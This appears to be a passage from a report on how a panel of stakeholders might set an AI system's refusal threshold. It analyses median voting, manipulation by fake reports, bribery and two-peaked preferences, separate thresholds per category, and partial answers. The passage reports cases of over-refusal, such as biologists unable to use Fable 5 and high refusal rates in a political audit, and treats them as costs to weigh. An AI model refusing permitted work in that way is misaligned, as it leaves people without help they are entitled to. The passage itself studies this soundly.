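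The evidence is less clear in a case from Southern California. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026) describes more than 20,000 messages sent through a campaign platform called CiviClick to an air-quality agency that usually receives a handful of comments on an item. The agency contacted a small sample of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about their letters. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that they might have forgotten and denied that AI wrote the letters. The agency acknowledged that five replies were too few to estimate how many messages were fake. A Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), reports that ten residents of the San Francisco Bay Area disowned messages sent in their names.

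Fake public comments are older than today's language models. Hanna (2018), in *House Democrats Want Investigation Into Fake Public Comments on Rules*, reported a warning from four members of Congress that at least five federal agencies had received falsely generated comments.

People can sometimes inflate a count without fake accounts. On regulations.gov, the US government's comment site, a person uploading a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to its public count. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026) describes how Marcum and Haddad raised one count from 310 to over a million in a test. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026. A refusal panel that weights organisations by their stated membership would have the same weakness unless it checked the numbers.

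A flood of reports would distort a median more directly than a flood of comments would distort a federal rule. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments, and that the substance of the arguments is what matters. Under the median, however, the number of reports on each side determines the result.

Fakes would also be harder to spot among cost ratios than among letters, because a number has no wording to compare. An attacker doesn't have to repeat one extreme figure, since random ratios between 200 and 900 would raise a median of 32 as much as 999 would. A burst of reports on one side is still a warning sign, but controlling who can report is a safer countermeasure. The developer can draw people at random, send each a single-use code and check their identity. Anyone else can submit evidence and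 arguments, which the panel reads but doesn't count as votes.

### Influence over the score

A stakeholder who can't move the median can try to change the classifier's scores. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 0.03 to a group of 1,000 toxin questions, 30 of which the labelling guide counts as harmful. The panel's ratio is 19, which sets the threshold at 0.05, so the system answers all of them. The health agency then persuades the developer to extend the guide to questions about lethal doses, so another 40 count as harmful. After the developer recalibrates the classifier, the group scores 0.07 and the system refuses all 1,000 questions. Under the old guide, the system would have refused them only if the panel's ratio were above 32, and the agency couldn't have raised it that far by changing the ratio it reported.

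The system refuses a request when *r* times the odds of harm, *p*/(1 − *p*), is at least 1. Multiplying the odds by *k* at every score therefore has the same effect as multiplying the ratio by *k*. In the example, the odds rise from 3/97 to 7/93, a factor of 2.4. If all the other odds rose by the same factor, the system would behave as if the panel had chosen a ratio of 46. A lenient stakeholder could do the reverse by narrowing the definition of harm or persuading the developer to adopt a calibration that lowers the scores.

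The drop in biology fallbacks after Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules suggests that definitions can have a large effect. Anthropic made that change openly to reduce mistaken refusals, but a stakeholder with influence over the same rules could change them for other reasons.

The people who label the training data are in effect a second panel. An and Du interpret training as implicitly applying a voting rule, and that rule may be easy to manipulate even if the first panel uses a median.

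The developer should therefore settle the labelling guide before it asks for ratios, and ask again if the guide changes. In the example, questions about lethal doses may be less dangerous on average than the 30 that already counted as harmful. If so, members should lower their ratios, which they can do only if the developer asks again. It also helps to keep a fixed set of test requests, rescore them after each update and publish which decisions have changed. If refusals on this set go up while the ratio stays at 19, the cause must be a change in the scores. Some changes will be honest corrections, so the developer also has to look at the reasons for them.

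### Payments and traded votes

The proof that coalitions can't manipulate the median assumes that their members have nothing to trade except their reports. In the earlier example of a day's traffic, tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 blocks 40 more harmful requests and refuses 1,960 more harmless ones. The civil-liberties group would lose 1,200 units and the biosecurity group would gain 38,000. If a unit is worth a dollar to both, the biosecurity group could pay the civil-liberties group $1,500 to report 99, and both would be better off. The teachers would want at least $1,600 and the app developer at least $1,800, so the civil-liberties group, which is the median member, is the cheapest to bribe.

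Elkind and colleagues note that finding the cheapest set of voters to bribe is computationally hard under several voting rules but easy when preferences are single-peaked. Single-peakedness is also the property that makes the median strategy-proof.

Payment can take forms other than cash, such as a grant from a funder or a trade of votes between two members on separate thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. Members should declare their funding and any agreements with each other. The developer should also ask questions if a member's report differs sharply from its answers in earlier comparisons.

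Secret reports make bribery riskier for the buyer, who can't easily check whether the seller kept the bargain. If the developer publishes the ratios without names, a buyer could still ask the seller to report an unusual figure, such as 99.37, and look for it in the list. Limiting reports to a short menu, such as 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, prevents this. Secrecy works less well on a five-member panel because the buyer may be able to tell from the median alone whether the seller complied.

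### When today's result affects later decisions

Members may also vote with later decisions in mind. Suppose the developer promises to review its exemptions for researchers if the panel adopts a ratio of 20 or more. The civil-liberties group wants that review, so it reports 20 instead of 19, which raises the median to 20. The group likes this ratio slightly less, but the review may benefit it much more. The rule is still strategy-proof when only the ratio is at stake, but here the group's report also affects whether the review happens.

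If the default follows the previous result, members have a reason to exaggerate now, because today's result will affect the next default. This is true even when the default is meant to protect against fake accounts, and phantoms fitted to last year's reports create the same incentive. The developer can weaken these incentives by scheduling reviews in advance, regardless of the result, and by setting defaults without using the panel's past votes. If reports bunch just above or below a figure that triggers a later decision, that is a sign that members are also trying to influence that decision.

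### Members who want to look tough

Exaggerating to impress the public doesn't change the result if a member's honest ratio is already on that side of the median, but the civil-liberties group's honest ratio is the median. If its supporters see 19 as too strict and it reports 4 to please them, the median falls to 9 and the threshold rises to 0.10. The group prefers 0.05, but it may care more about its reputation than about the difference.

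A member that campaigns publicly for a particular figure may have a motive to report it even if its private comparisons pointed to a different ratio. The developer can weaken this motive by publishing the figures without names and letting an independent auditor check that each came from a real member. But an organisation that speaks for other people may owe them an account of how it voted, and secrecy would prevent them from checking whether it represented them faithfully. Members drawn by lot represent only themselves, so the developer can keep their reports secret without this problem.

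## Contested content, where preferences have more than one peak

The panel's members have so far weighed the two errors differently, but each has had single-peaked preferences. That is harder to assume for contested categories such as hate speech, where stakeholders disagree about what is harmful as well as how serious the harm is. A thoughtful and honest member can have two peaks on such content, and the median rule then gives that member a reason to misreport.

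### A panel with a two-peaked member

Suppose a developer tests a classifier for hateful content on 1,000 requests. Of these, 800 score low, 100 medium and 100 high. The high scores go mostly to text that contains slurs, and the medium scores mostly to political material that attacks a minority in polite language.

The civil-liberties group, whose cost ratio is 19, reads samples from each band. It concludes that only 1% of requests in the high band are harmful, because nearly everyone there is quoting historical documents or reclaiming words once used against them. It puts the harmful share at 20% in the middling band and 1% in the low band. By its estimates, there are 8 harmful requests in the low band, 20 in the middling band and 1 in the high band.

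- If the system refuses nothing, it answers all 29 harmful requests, which costs the group 29 × 19 = 551.
- If it refuses the high band, it answers 28 harmful requests and refuses 99 harmless ones, which costs 532 + 99 = 631.
- If it refuses the middling band as well, it answers 8 harmful requests and refuses 179 harmless ones, which costs 152 + 179 = 331.
- If it refuses everything, it refuses 971 harmless requests, which costs 971.

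As the threshold gets stricter, the group likes it less, then more, then less again. Its first choice is refusing the middling and high bands, but it has a second peak at refusing nothing. This is because the share of requests it believes harmful rises above its 5% cut-off in the middling band and drops back below it in the high band.

The app developer and the teachers' group complete a panel of three. Both think 1% of the low band and 5% of the middling band are harmful. For the high band, the app developer estimates 15% and the teachers estimate 30%. With their ratios of 4 and 9, each one's preferences have a single peak.

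| The system refuses | Cost to app developer | Cost to teachers' group | Cost to civil-liberties group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **112** | 387 | 551 |
| High band | 137 | **187** | 631 |
| Middling and high bands | 212 | 237 | **331** |
| Everything | 972 | 957 | 971 |

If all three report honestly, the median is to refuse the high band, which gives the civil-liberties group a loss of 631 units. If the group reports "refuse nothing" instead, that becomes the median, and its loss falls to 551. The group therefore gains by voting for the most lenient threshold on the menu, even though it has the strictest peak. The teachers' loss rises by 200 units. The developer would also misread the panel, since two of the three reports now favour refusing nothing, although two of the three members would rather refuse both bands than nothing.

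The median is also no longer the majority's choice, because that property depends on every ranking being single-peaked, as Nakada and Yoshimura note in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026). Here, refusing the high band loses two to one to refusing nothing. Refusing nothing loses to refusing both bands, and refusing both bands loses to refusing the high band. The votes therefore form a cycle, which could not happen if preferences were single-peaked along any shared order.

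The civil-liberties group takes a risk by misreporting. If one of the other members had also wanted to refuse both bands, an honest report would have reduced the group's cost to 331, while the false one could have left it at 551 or 631. The false report is safe only if the group knows that both other members want a more lenient threshold than it does, which it may well know on a subject where organisations campaign in public.

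### Where second peaks come from

The civil-liberties group has two peaks because it disagrees with the classifier about which requests are harmful. Such disagreements are common at the line between hate speech and political speech. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Some of those who objected to guardrails called them censorship, and one wanted the model to allow "supposed 'hate speech'". No cost ratio expresses that view, because the respondent rejects the label itself.

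Dual-use security work, which serves both attackers and defenders, can produce the same pattern for a different reason. In Scale's study of student defenders, words such as "exploit" made refusals of legitimate requests more likely. A security firm might conclude that the highest scores belong mainly to defenders, who use the trade's vocabulary, and that attackers get middling scores because they have learned to phrase their requests more blandly. The firm's preferences would then have two peaks, like the civil-liberties group's. Data can't settle whether a polite attack on a minority is hateful, but the disagreement over security requests is partly about facts, and a developer that can establish who sent a sample of them may be able to settle it.

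Even with agreed labels and calibrated scores, a member with different cost ratios for different subjects can have two peaks over a common threshold, as in the earlier case of poisons and drug doses. Suppose a member has a ratio of 4 for sexual content and 99 for security. The day's requests include 100 for sexual fiction that score 0.10 and 100 about software flaws that score 0.03. Refusing the fiction costs the member 90 units, while answering it would cost 40. Refusing the security requests costs 97 units, while answering them would cost 297. The member would like the system to answer the fiction and refuse the security requests, but no single threshold does that. Compared with answering both, refusing both is 150 units better and refusing only the fiction is 50 units worse, so the member's preferences dip between two peaks. Within each category the member has one peak, at 0.20 for sexual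 content and 0.01 for security, so separate thresholds would remove the problem. A developer can create the problem by accident if it merges several filters into one overall safety score.

Other people prefer either extreme to a compromise. A parents' group might want an assistant either to refuse all sexual content or to carry a plain warning that it is for adults. The group might regard a filter that catches half the material as the worst choice, because it gives parents false confidence. Someone else might feel that a system takes sides when it answers some political questions and refuses others. If it refuses all of them or none, its refusals at least can't favour anyone.

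That worry has some basis in how current systems behave. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that GPT refused to answer on abortion 7% of the time, while five other systems refused between 76% and 100% of the time. Three systems, including GPT, refused conservative users significantly more often than other users. These results show that partial refusal can fall unevenly on different groups, though the audit measured model behavior rather than stakeholder preferences.

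Some evidence also suggests that people readily accept compromise, at least within a single reply. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated 3,840 replies to sensitive requests. They rated full answers highest, "partial compliance" second and flat refusals lowest. Partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable details, had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal on measures such as helpfulness and satisfaction. It was the best-liked form of refusal whether participants were playing someone with a harmless or malicious motive.

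The halfway reply's ratings suggest that all-or-nothing views are uncommon, but the evidence is limited. Participants rated the replies as users, and a user who wants an answer will usually prefer half of one to none. People who worry about what strangers do with the answers might rank the replies differently. An average can also hide a minority who like the halfway reply least. And a person may be happy with a vague reply to one request yet object to a threshold that blocks half of all similar requests.

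### What surveys show about disagreement

No study appears to have tested whether people have one peak or several when they choose among refusal thresholds. Researchers have measured disagreement between people, which is easy to confuse with multiple peaks in one person's preferences. In the original five-member panel, the members' preferred thresholds differ by a factor of 250, yet each member has a single peak. Surveys can still show where people dispute the labels, which is where second peaks are most likely.

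For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people from 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to a series of prompts. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

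The 80% figure measures agreement with OpenAI's rules as a model interprets them, so it doesn't show how much the participants agreed with each other. OpenAI also notes that participants judged each behaviour in isolation. Someone who ranked replies to a request for erotica, for example, didn't have to consider the safety of children. Choosing a refusal threshold requires that kind of trade-off, so the same people might take different positions on a panel.

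A follow-up project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at the reasons behind the rankings by having participants rate criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and add their own. In one prompt, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead asked how to avoid hiring them without being sued. On average, participants favoured both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that didn't scold the manager. The full dataset includes both criteria, but neither appears in the condensed version, which is limited to a few highly rated criteria that are compatible with each other.

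Hitzig and colleagues then used the average ratings to predict which of two new replies people would prefer. The predictions matched individual choices a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and matched the whole group's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A developer that inferred each stakeholder's position from such averages would therefore often be wrong.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) examined how disagreement varies with the level of harm. The researchers used a language model to write prompts at eleven levels, from harmless to plainly harmful, and selected 150, emphasizing borderline cases. One hundred people then rated every prompt from 0 to 100. Ratings varied more for prompts from the middle of the scale to fairly near the top. One of the most divisive prompts asked which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm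 incidents.

A contested category is therefore likely to cause trouble in the middling and high bands, as it did for the civil-liberties group. The correlation between a prompt's intended level and its average rating was 0.59, so even the average ratings would put many prompts in a different order from the intended one. But the prompts were chosen to be ambiguous, and a classifier trained on human labels might do better on ordinary traffic.

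Personal traits don't help much in predicting someone's ratings. People with more experience of online abuse and heavier users of social media gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Together, such traits explained about 2% of the variation, while the content of the prompts explained 27%. Including interactions between traits raised the 2% to about 7%. Li and colleagues point out that their design limits how much traits can explain, since most of the variation is between prompts. Even so, a developer can't assume that a panel representative in age and party will also be representative in its views about harm.

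Differences between countries seem to follow a similar pattern. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a March 2024 survey of about 1,800 people in each of Germany and the United States, who rated from 1 to 7 how important various features were when choosing an AI service. Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content scored 5.65 in the United States and 5.29 in Germany, while reducing bias scored 5.54 in the United States and 4.75 in Germany. The gap between the countries was more than twice as large for bias, where people are more likely to dispute what counts as a fault. But individual answers within each country had a standard deviation of about 1.7 on both questions, so two people from the same country will often differ by far more than the national averages do.

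Within countries, women rated safety about half a point higher than men, and supporters of the US Democrats and the German Greens were keener on both features than other people. Less predictably, people who valued free speech more also rated safety measures slightly higher. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that the public may not regard a machine's output as speech in the same sense as a person's. Whatever the explanation, a developer shouldn't guess a civil-liberties group's position on refusals from its name. The answers also date from early 2024, when far fewer people used these systems.

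Some of the responses that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied are closer to outright opposition. Only 11% of people mentioned guardrails. Of these, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them and 11% had mixed feelings. These percentages are rough, because the last two groups total only 56 people and the two human coders who classified a sample of the responses agreed only moderately. Many of the people with mixed feelings wanted guardrails that users could override after a warning. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found similar conditions throughout the data, with people separating what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. If asked for a single threshold, such a person may give a number that doesn't reflect their view.

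Two of these datasets could support a rough test for second peaks. Each person in the PluriHarms study rated all 150 prompts, so a researcher could order the prompts by a classifier's scores and check whether each person's ratings rise above a cut-off once or several times. Repeated crossings would be a warning of a second peak, although a rating from 0 to 100 isn't a probability of harm. In the data OpenAI has released, participants ranked four replies per prompt. A researcher could sort those replies from strictest to most lenient and count how many rankings have a single peak. One in three random rankings of four options would have a single peak, so the test would need many prompts per person.

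### What other rules can offer

If second peaks turn out to be common, the designer may have few alternative rules that give members no reason to misreport their preferences. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if members may rank the thresholds in any order, any such rule is either a dictatorship or has at most two possible outcomes.

In a vote between two thresholds, nobody can gain by voting for the one they like less. But someone has to choose the two thresholds, and in the hateful-content panel that choice decides the result. A developer who wants the system to refuse nothing can offer that against refusing only the high band. One who wants to refuse both bands can offer that against refusing nothing, and one who wants to refuse only the high band can offer that against refusing both. Each developer wins two votes to one, even though every member votes honestly.

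The same limit reappears when everyone has single-dipped preferences, meaning each person has a worst threshold and likes others more the further they are from it. Economists usually illustrate such preferences with a prison that every resident wants as far away as possible. Members who reason by expected cost could have them if they thought the classifier's scores were backwards. The parents' group, which detests the half-effective filter, may have them too. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (Alcalde-Unzu, Gallo and Vorsatz, 2024) reports earlier proofs that every strategy-proof rule for such a group has at most two possible outcomes.

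Their own work concerns groups that contain both types, as when a town chooses a site for a dog park that dog owners want close to home and other residents want far away. If it is public knowledge who has a peak and who has a dip, every strategy-proof rule works in two steps. First, the members with peaks report them, which narrows the choice to one outcome or two neighbouring ones. If two remain, the members with dips report their dips, and the rule uses all the reports to choose between the two outcomes.

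Suppose the permitted thresholds are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.20. The health agency has its peak at 0.01 and the app developer at 0.20, while a third member, a company, has a dip. The designer places one phantom on the pair {0.01, 0.05}, which counts as lying between those two thresholds. The median of the two peaks and the phantom is the pair, so the company's report decides between 0.01 and 0.05. If the company likes 0.01 least, the rule adopts 0.05, and otherwise it adopts 0.01. The company can't gain by lying because it always gets whichever of the two it prefers. The app developer would like a higher threshold, but reporting a peak of 0.05 leaves the median at the same pair, and reporting 0.01 makes 0.01 the outcome.

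Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues show that these rules also resist manipulation by groups. The rules are of limited use for refusals, though, because a developer rarely knows each stakeholder's type. If it asked, a member might lie. Earlier papers they cite prove that when anyone may have either type, dictatorship is again the only strategy-proof rule with more than two outcomes. Many stakeholders may also fit neither type. The civil-liberties group has two peaks with a dip between them, so even the two-step rules wouldn't be safe from manipulation with it on the panel.

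Members may instead have single-peaked preferences along an order that the developer doesn't know. Take four policies on sexual content: refuse all of it, allow medical information only, allow romance without explicit scenes, and allow anything to adults who verify their age. Members might agree to order these by how explicit the permitted text is or by how likely it is to reach a child, and the two orders differ. Narayanan (2021), in *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty*, studies this by having members report both the order and their own preferences.

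If there are more than three options and the designer thinks any order is possible, the plain median is the only rule that works for an odd number of members while treating people alike and respecting unanimous choices, and no such rule works for an even number. This is because a phantom in the middle of one order could be at the end of another, so the designer can't place it consistently. Narayanan also finds that a wide range of phantom rules becomes available again if at least one member prefers to tell the truth about the order whenever lying brings no benefit.

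This would be more helpful if members of a panel on contested content shared an order. Narayanan has in mind a committee that talks until it settles on a common concern. A panel on sexual content might do so, but the hateful-content panel can't because its majority votes form a cycle.

### Which median rules give the least reason to misreport

A developer may still prefer some kind of median if it expects most members to have one peak most of the time. It can then choose phantoms that limit the damage when a member has more than one. To compare rules, Arribillaga and Massó (2014), in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*, list the preferences with which a member could gain by misreporting under each rule, given at least one set of reports from the other members. They count a rule as less manipulable than another if the other's list contains every preference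 on its list and at least one more.

For rules that can produce any outcome on the scale, comparisons of manipulability depend only on the lowest and highest of the *n* − 1 phantoms. Of two such rules, the one with the narrower span between these phantoms is less manipulable, provided that its span lies inside the other's. If a member's peak is within a rule's span, an honest report can lead to any outcome in the span but to none outside it. The member therefore has no reason to misreport as long as its preferences are single-peaked within the span and it prefers each end to everything beyond that end. It may rank the outcomes beyond an end in any order.

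The phantom rules discussed for the original five-member panel compare as follows.

| Phantoms, as cost ratios | Span | Manipulability |
|---|---|---|
| Two at each end (plain median) | Whole scale | Among the most manipulable |
| One at each end, two at 30 | Whole scale | Same as the plain median |
| 10, 30, 30, 100 | 10 to 100 | Lower |
| Four at 30 | 30 only | Lowest for a rule that can reach every ratio |

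By this measure, the default of 30 in the second row gives no protection against members with two peaks, because with a single phantom at each end the threshold can still land anywhere on the scale. This may surprise a developer that added the default to make the threshold harder to move. Legal floors and ceilings do help because they remove some outcomes, and a threshold that ignores the panel can't be manipulated at all.

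Arribillaga and Massó point out that once preferences can take any shape, a phantom anywhere but at the ends can produce an outcome that every member likes less than some alternative. For example, suppose two members of a new hateful-content panel share the civil-liberties group's views. The third also has a ratio of 19 and differs only in thinking that 6% of the middling band is harmful, not 20%. The third member's costs are 285 for refusing nothing, 365 for refusing the high band and 345 for refusing both bands. If the designer has put both phantoms on refusing the high band, the rule selects that option. All three members would rather refuse both bands, which the plain median would have chosen.

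The ranking also doesn't measure how easy a profitable lie is to find. *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* studies obvious manipulations, which are lies that look better than honesty to someone who compares only the worst cases of each, or only the best cases. It proves that a rule has none exactly when, for any outcome a member can block with some report, every report except one naming that outcome also blocks it. Under the plain median with three or more members, no member can block an outcome alone, because an outcome that all the others report always wins. The plain median therefore has no obvious manipulations, even when members have two peaks.

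With all four phantoms at 30, obvious manipulations exist. Suppose a member likes a ratio of 200 best and 100 least. If it reports 200 and the other four members report 100, the nine figures are four 30s, four 100s and one 200, so the median is 100. If it reports 30 instead, the result is 30 whatever the others do, so it can see that this avoids its worst outcome without knowing anything about them. The phantoms that rank best in Arribillaga and Massó's comparison therefore do worse than the plain median at preventing obvious manipulations.

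A more recent paper, *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026), proposes comparing rules by how much a member must know about the others to misreport without risk. This seems the most useful of the three standards for a refusal panel. The civil-liberties group could misreport safely because it knew that both other members wanted a more lenient threshold. On a small panel of organisations with public positions, members can easily learn what the others want, so a narrow span of phantoms may be worth the bad compromises it produces. In a consultation with thousands of participants, one person's report will hardly ever change the median, so even participants with a second peak have little to gain by lying, and the plain median is the simpler choice.

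## What to do when one threshold does not fit

A large consultation can tolerate a few people whose preferences have two peaks, but a small panel judging contested content usually can't. The developer can try to remove the second peaks or use a rule that works despite them. Often the simplest first step is to set separate thresholds for different kinds of content.

### Separate thresholds for separate categories

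In the hateful-content example, the civil-liberties group wanted the system to refuse the middling band and answer everything else, which no single threshold can do. Suppose the developer can tell polite attacks on minorities apart from text containing slurs, and these two categories match the middling and high bands exactly. With a separate threshold for each category, the system could refuse only the polite attacks. The group's loss would then be 251 units, compared with 331 under its best single threshold.

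With separate thresholds, the civil-liberties group still has to win each vote. The app developer and the teachers want the system to answer the polite attacks, and the app developer and the civil-liberties group want it to answer the text with slurs. The system therefore answers everything, and the civil-liberties group loses 551 units and the teachers lose 387. With a single threshold, the civil-liberties group got the same result by misreporting. Splitting the threshold removes the reason to lie, but the teachers are no better off than when the group lied.

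With several categories, members can't gain by misreporting if moving one threshold towards a member's peak always helps that member, whatever the other thresholds are. This is because an honest report gets the member the closest threshold they can reach in each category. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti, in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, define single-peaked preferences over several dimensions and show that every strategy-proof rule that can produce every possible outcome is a generalized median. Preferences are separable when a member's ranking of thresholds in one category doesn't depend on the thresholds in the others. For such preferences, *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1981) shows that a strategy-proof rule that always respects a unanimous first choice must decide each category from the reports on that category alone.

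Stakeholders who reason by expected cost have separable preferences, because their costs in different categories add up. Separability fails when categories interact. If an attacker needs help with both chemistry and engineering, a strict chemistry filter makes a lenient engineering filter less dangerous. Border and Jordan prove that if a rule must allow for even small interactions like this, only dictatorship is strategy-proof. The developer should therefore put subjects that interact strongly into the same category.

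A shared limit on refusals also links categories. Suppose a company lets the system refuse at most 2% of all traffic, and three members each want to refuse 1% in two of three categories, each leaving out a different category. The median in every category is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%. Scaling them down to fit the limit would give members a reason to misreport, as it did in the budget rule that Puppe and Rollmann tested. It is better to set the ratios without a cap on total refusals.

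### Packages that nobody wants

Even with separable preferences, separate votes can produce a package of thresholds that every member likes less than some other package. Nehring and Puppe's *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Voting Rules* gives an example with three voters and three yes-or-no issues that is easy to apply to refusals. Suppose a stricter threshold in each of three categories would block 10 more harmful requests and refuse 130 more harmless ones. Each member has a cost ratio of 23 in the category it cares about most and 10 in the other two. The table shows what each member would gain or lose from the stricter thresholds.

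| Member | Biology | Cybersecurity | Sexual content | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | +100 | −30 | −30 | +40 |
| Security firm | −30 | +100 | −30 | +40 |
| Parents' group | −30 | −30 | +100 | +40 |

Each stricter threshold loses by two votes to one, so none is adopted, although all three members would be 40 units better off with the whole package. They could get it by agreeing to vote for every stricter threshold. No group can gain by misreporting together on a single scale, but groups can when there are several thresholds. On a five-member panel, three members could make the same deal at the expense of the other two.

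The problem doesn't arise if the panel has an odd number of members and takes a plain median in each of two categories. *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting* (Özkal-Sanver and Sanver, 2003) shows that for yes-or-no proposals this is the only case in which separate votes that treat people alike guarantee an efficient result. Nehring and Puppe show that efficiency with two categories requires the same majorities in both. They also point out that Border and Jordan were wrong to claim that efficiency is impossible without a dictator even with two categories.

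If a developer uses strict phantoms for biology only, the rule can choose a pair of thresholds that every member likes less than another available pair. Suppose any two of five members can insist on a stricter biology threshold, while a stricter threshold for sexual content takes three. Two members want both thresholds stricter but care more about sexual content. The other three want neither stricter but object more to stricter biology filtering. The rule tightens biology and leaves sexual content alone, although all five would prefer the reverse. For catastrophic risks, the extra caution may well be worth this loss of efficiency, but the developer should know about it.

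Each additional category also needs its own labelled data and calibration, and stakeholders may disagree about its boundaries, so a few broad categories are probably better than dozens of narrow ones.

### Votes between two options

Splitting doesn't help a stakeholder who objects to any halfway position within a category. If most of the panel feels this way about sexual content, as the parents' group did, the developer can hold a majority vote between refusing all of it and answering all of it behind an adults-only warning. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves that with two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only strategy-proof rule that always picks one winner and treats both voters and options alike. This holds whatever shape people's preferences have. However, anyone who wants a compromise can't vote for one.

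The larger difficulty is deciding who picks the options. In the hateful-content panel, the choice of pair alone determined the winner. Often one of the two is the policy that applies if the vote fails, and a bad fallback gives whoever writes the proposal a lot of power. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses this for local budgets, where officials who want to spend as much as possible make voters a take-it-or-leave-it offer. When the fallback is below what the median voter wants, lowering it further never reduces the budget officials can get approved, and often increases it. In Oregon, the fallback for school districts depended on what each had spent in 1916.

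The same thing can happen to the original five-member panel, even though every member has single-peaked preferences. For example, the day's traffic described earlier could include another 1,000 requests that score between 0.05 and 0.20, averaging 0.10, and 1,000 that score between 0.20 and 0.50, averaging 0.30. The permitted thresholds are 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50, and the developer wants the most lenient one it can get.

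| Fallback | Cost of the fallback to the median member | Most lenient threshold that can pass | Cost of that threshold to the median member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | None above 0.05 | – |
| 0.01 | 1,200 | 0.20 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,600 | 0.50 | 6,000 |

Losses are measured in units above the median member's best threshold. If the fallback is 0.001, three of the five members would vote for 0.50, which is far more lenient than any member wants.

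Holding several votes in a row can make matters worse. Suppose the system in the hateful-content example currently refuses nothing, and the chair can make two proposals in a row. The chair's first choice is refusing only the high band, followed by refusing both the middling and high bands, then refusing nothing. The chair first proposes refusing both bands. Members can see that if this passes, the chair will propose refusing only the high band, and a majority will agree. If it fails, the chair will propose refusing both bands again, and that will pass. The app developer and the teachers prefer the first outcome, so they vote for the proposal, and the chair gets its favourite. Yet two of the three members, the app developer and the civil-liberties group, would rather have kept the original policy.

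According to *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), a chair with enough rounds always gets their favourite outcome if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer to it. In the standard spatial model of voting, this condition almost always holds when a decision has three or more dimensions, but typically not when it has one or two. A panel should therefore hold a single vote between two options, published in advance by someone with no stake in the result, rather than vote on packages of category thresholds that a chair revises from round to round. Letting members nominate the options would not solve the problem, because more than two outcomes would then be possible and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would apply again.

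### Different thresholds for different users

Some disagreements are about who is asking. Suppose 1,000 questions about toxins score 0.03, so 30 are harmful and 970 are harmless. Users verified as nurses or researchers ask 600 of the harmless questions and one of the harmful ones. About 0.17% of the questions from verified users are then harmful, compared with about 7.3% of those from everyone else.

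At the panel's ratio of 19, the system would answer all 1,000 questions without the check. With the check, it answers only verified users, which blocks 29 harmful requests but also 370 harmless ones. If the ratio were 99, the system would refuse everyone without the check. With it, 600 professionals would get answers, but one harmful request would also be answered. Verification is most valuable in this second case, which is closer to the position of the biologists who couldn't use Fable 5 for their work.

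Verification changes the estimate of *p*, so the panel doesn't need to vote on a new ratio. It also narrows the disagreement over verified users. At a 0.17% chance of harm, every member except the biosecurity group wants the system to answer, whereas the panel was split three to two at 3%. But this depends on how well the check works. If ten harmful questions came from verified accounts instead of one, the chance of harm would rise to 1.6%, and the health agency would also want the system to refuse.

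The check also has to happen outside the conversation, because anyone can type that they have permission. Anthropic's access scheme for vetted organisations deals with this problem but does little for students or independent researchers, who may end up worse off than before verification, like the people behind the 370 harmless questions above.

Age-based settings work differently, because they change the cost ratio. A parents' group might have a ratio of 4 for sexual content shown to adults and 99 for the same content shown to children. The group would have to blend the two ratios to propose a single threshold for everyone. With separate age groups, the panel can take a median for each, just as it would for two categories. If the system estimates ages instead of checking them, some children will get the adult threshold and some adults will get the children's threshold. The panel should see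 how often each error occurs before it chooses its ratios.

A developer can also let the companies that build on its model choose their own thresholds, within limits and with a default set by the panel. A publisher of crime fiction and a homework app, for example, may reasonably want different thresholds for violence. This works when the harm falls mainly on a product's own users, who can choose another product. It doesn't work for weapons or malware, because an attacker will look for the most lenient product, and the most lenient setting that any company can choose is then in effect the threshold for everyone.

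### Partial answers

The system can also do something between answering and refusing. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, for example, a weaker model answered it. A system could also give a partial answer that covers the subject in general terms without usable details.

Suppose a partial answer to a harmful request does a share *h* of the harm that a full answer would, and a partial answer to a harmless request costs a share *u* of what a refusal would. Its expected cost is

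*p* × *h* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *u*.

Comparing this with the losses from answering fully and from refusing gives two cut-offs, which are easiest to write as odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). A partial answer is better than a full one when the odds of harm exceed *u*/((1 − *h*) × *r*). Refusing is better than a partial answer when the odds exceed (1 − *u*)/(*h* × *r*). The first cut-off is below the second only if *u* + *h* is less than 1. Otherwise, a partial answer is never the single best response.

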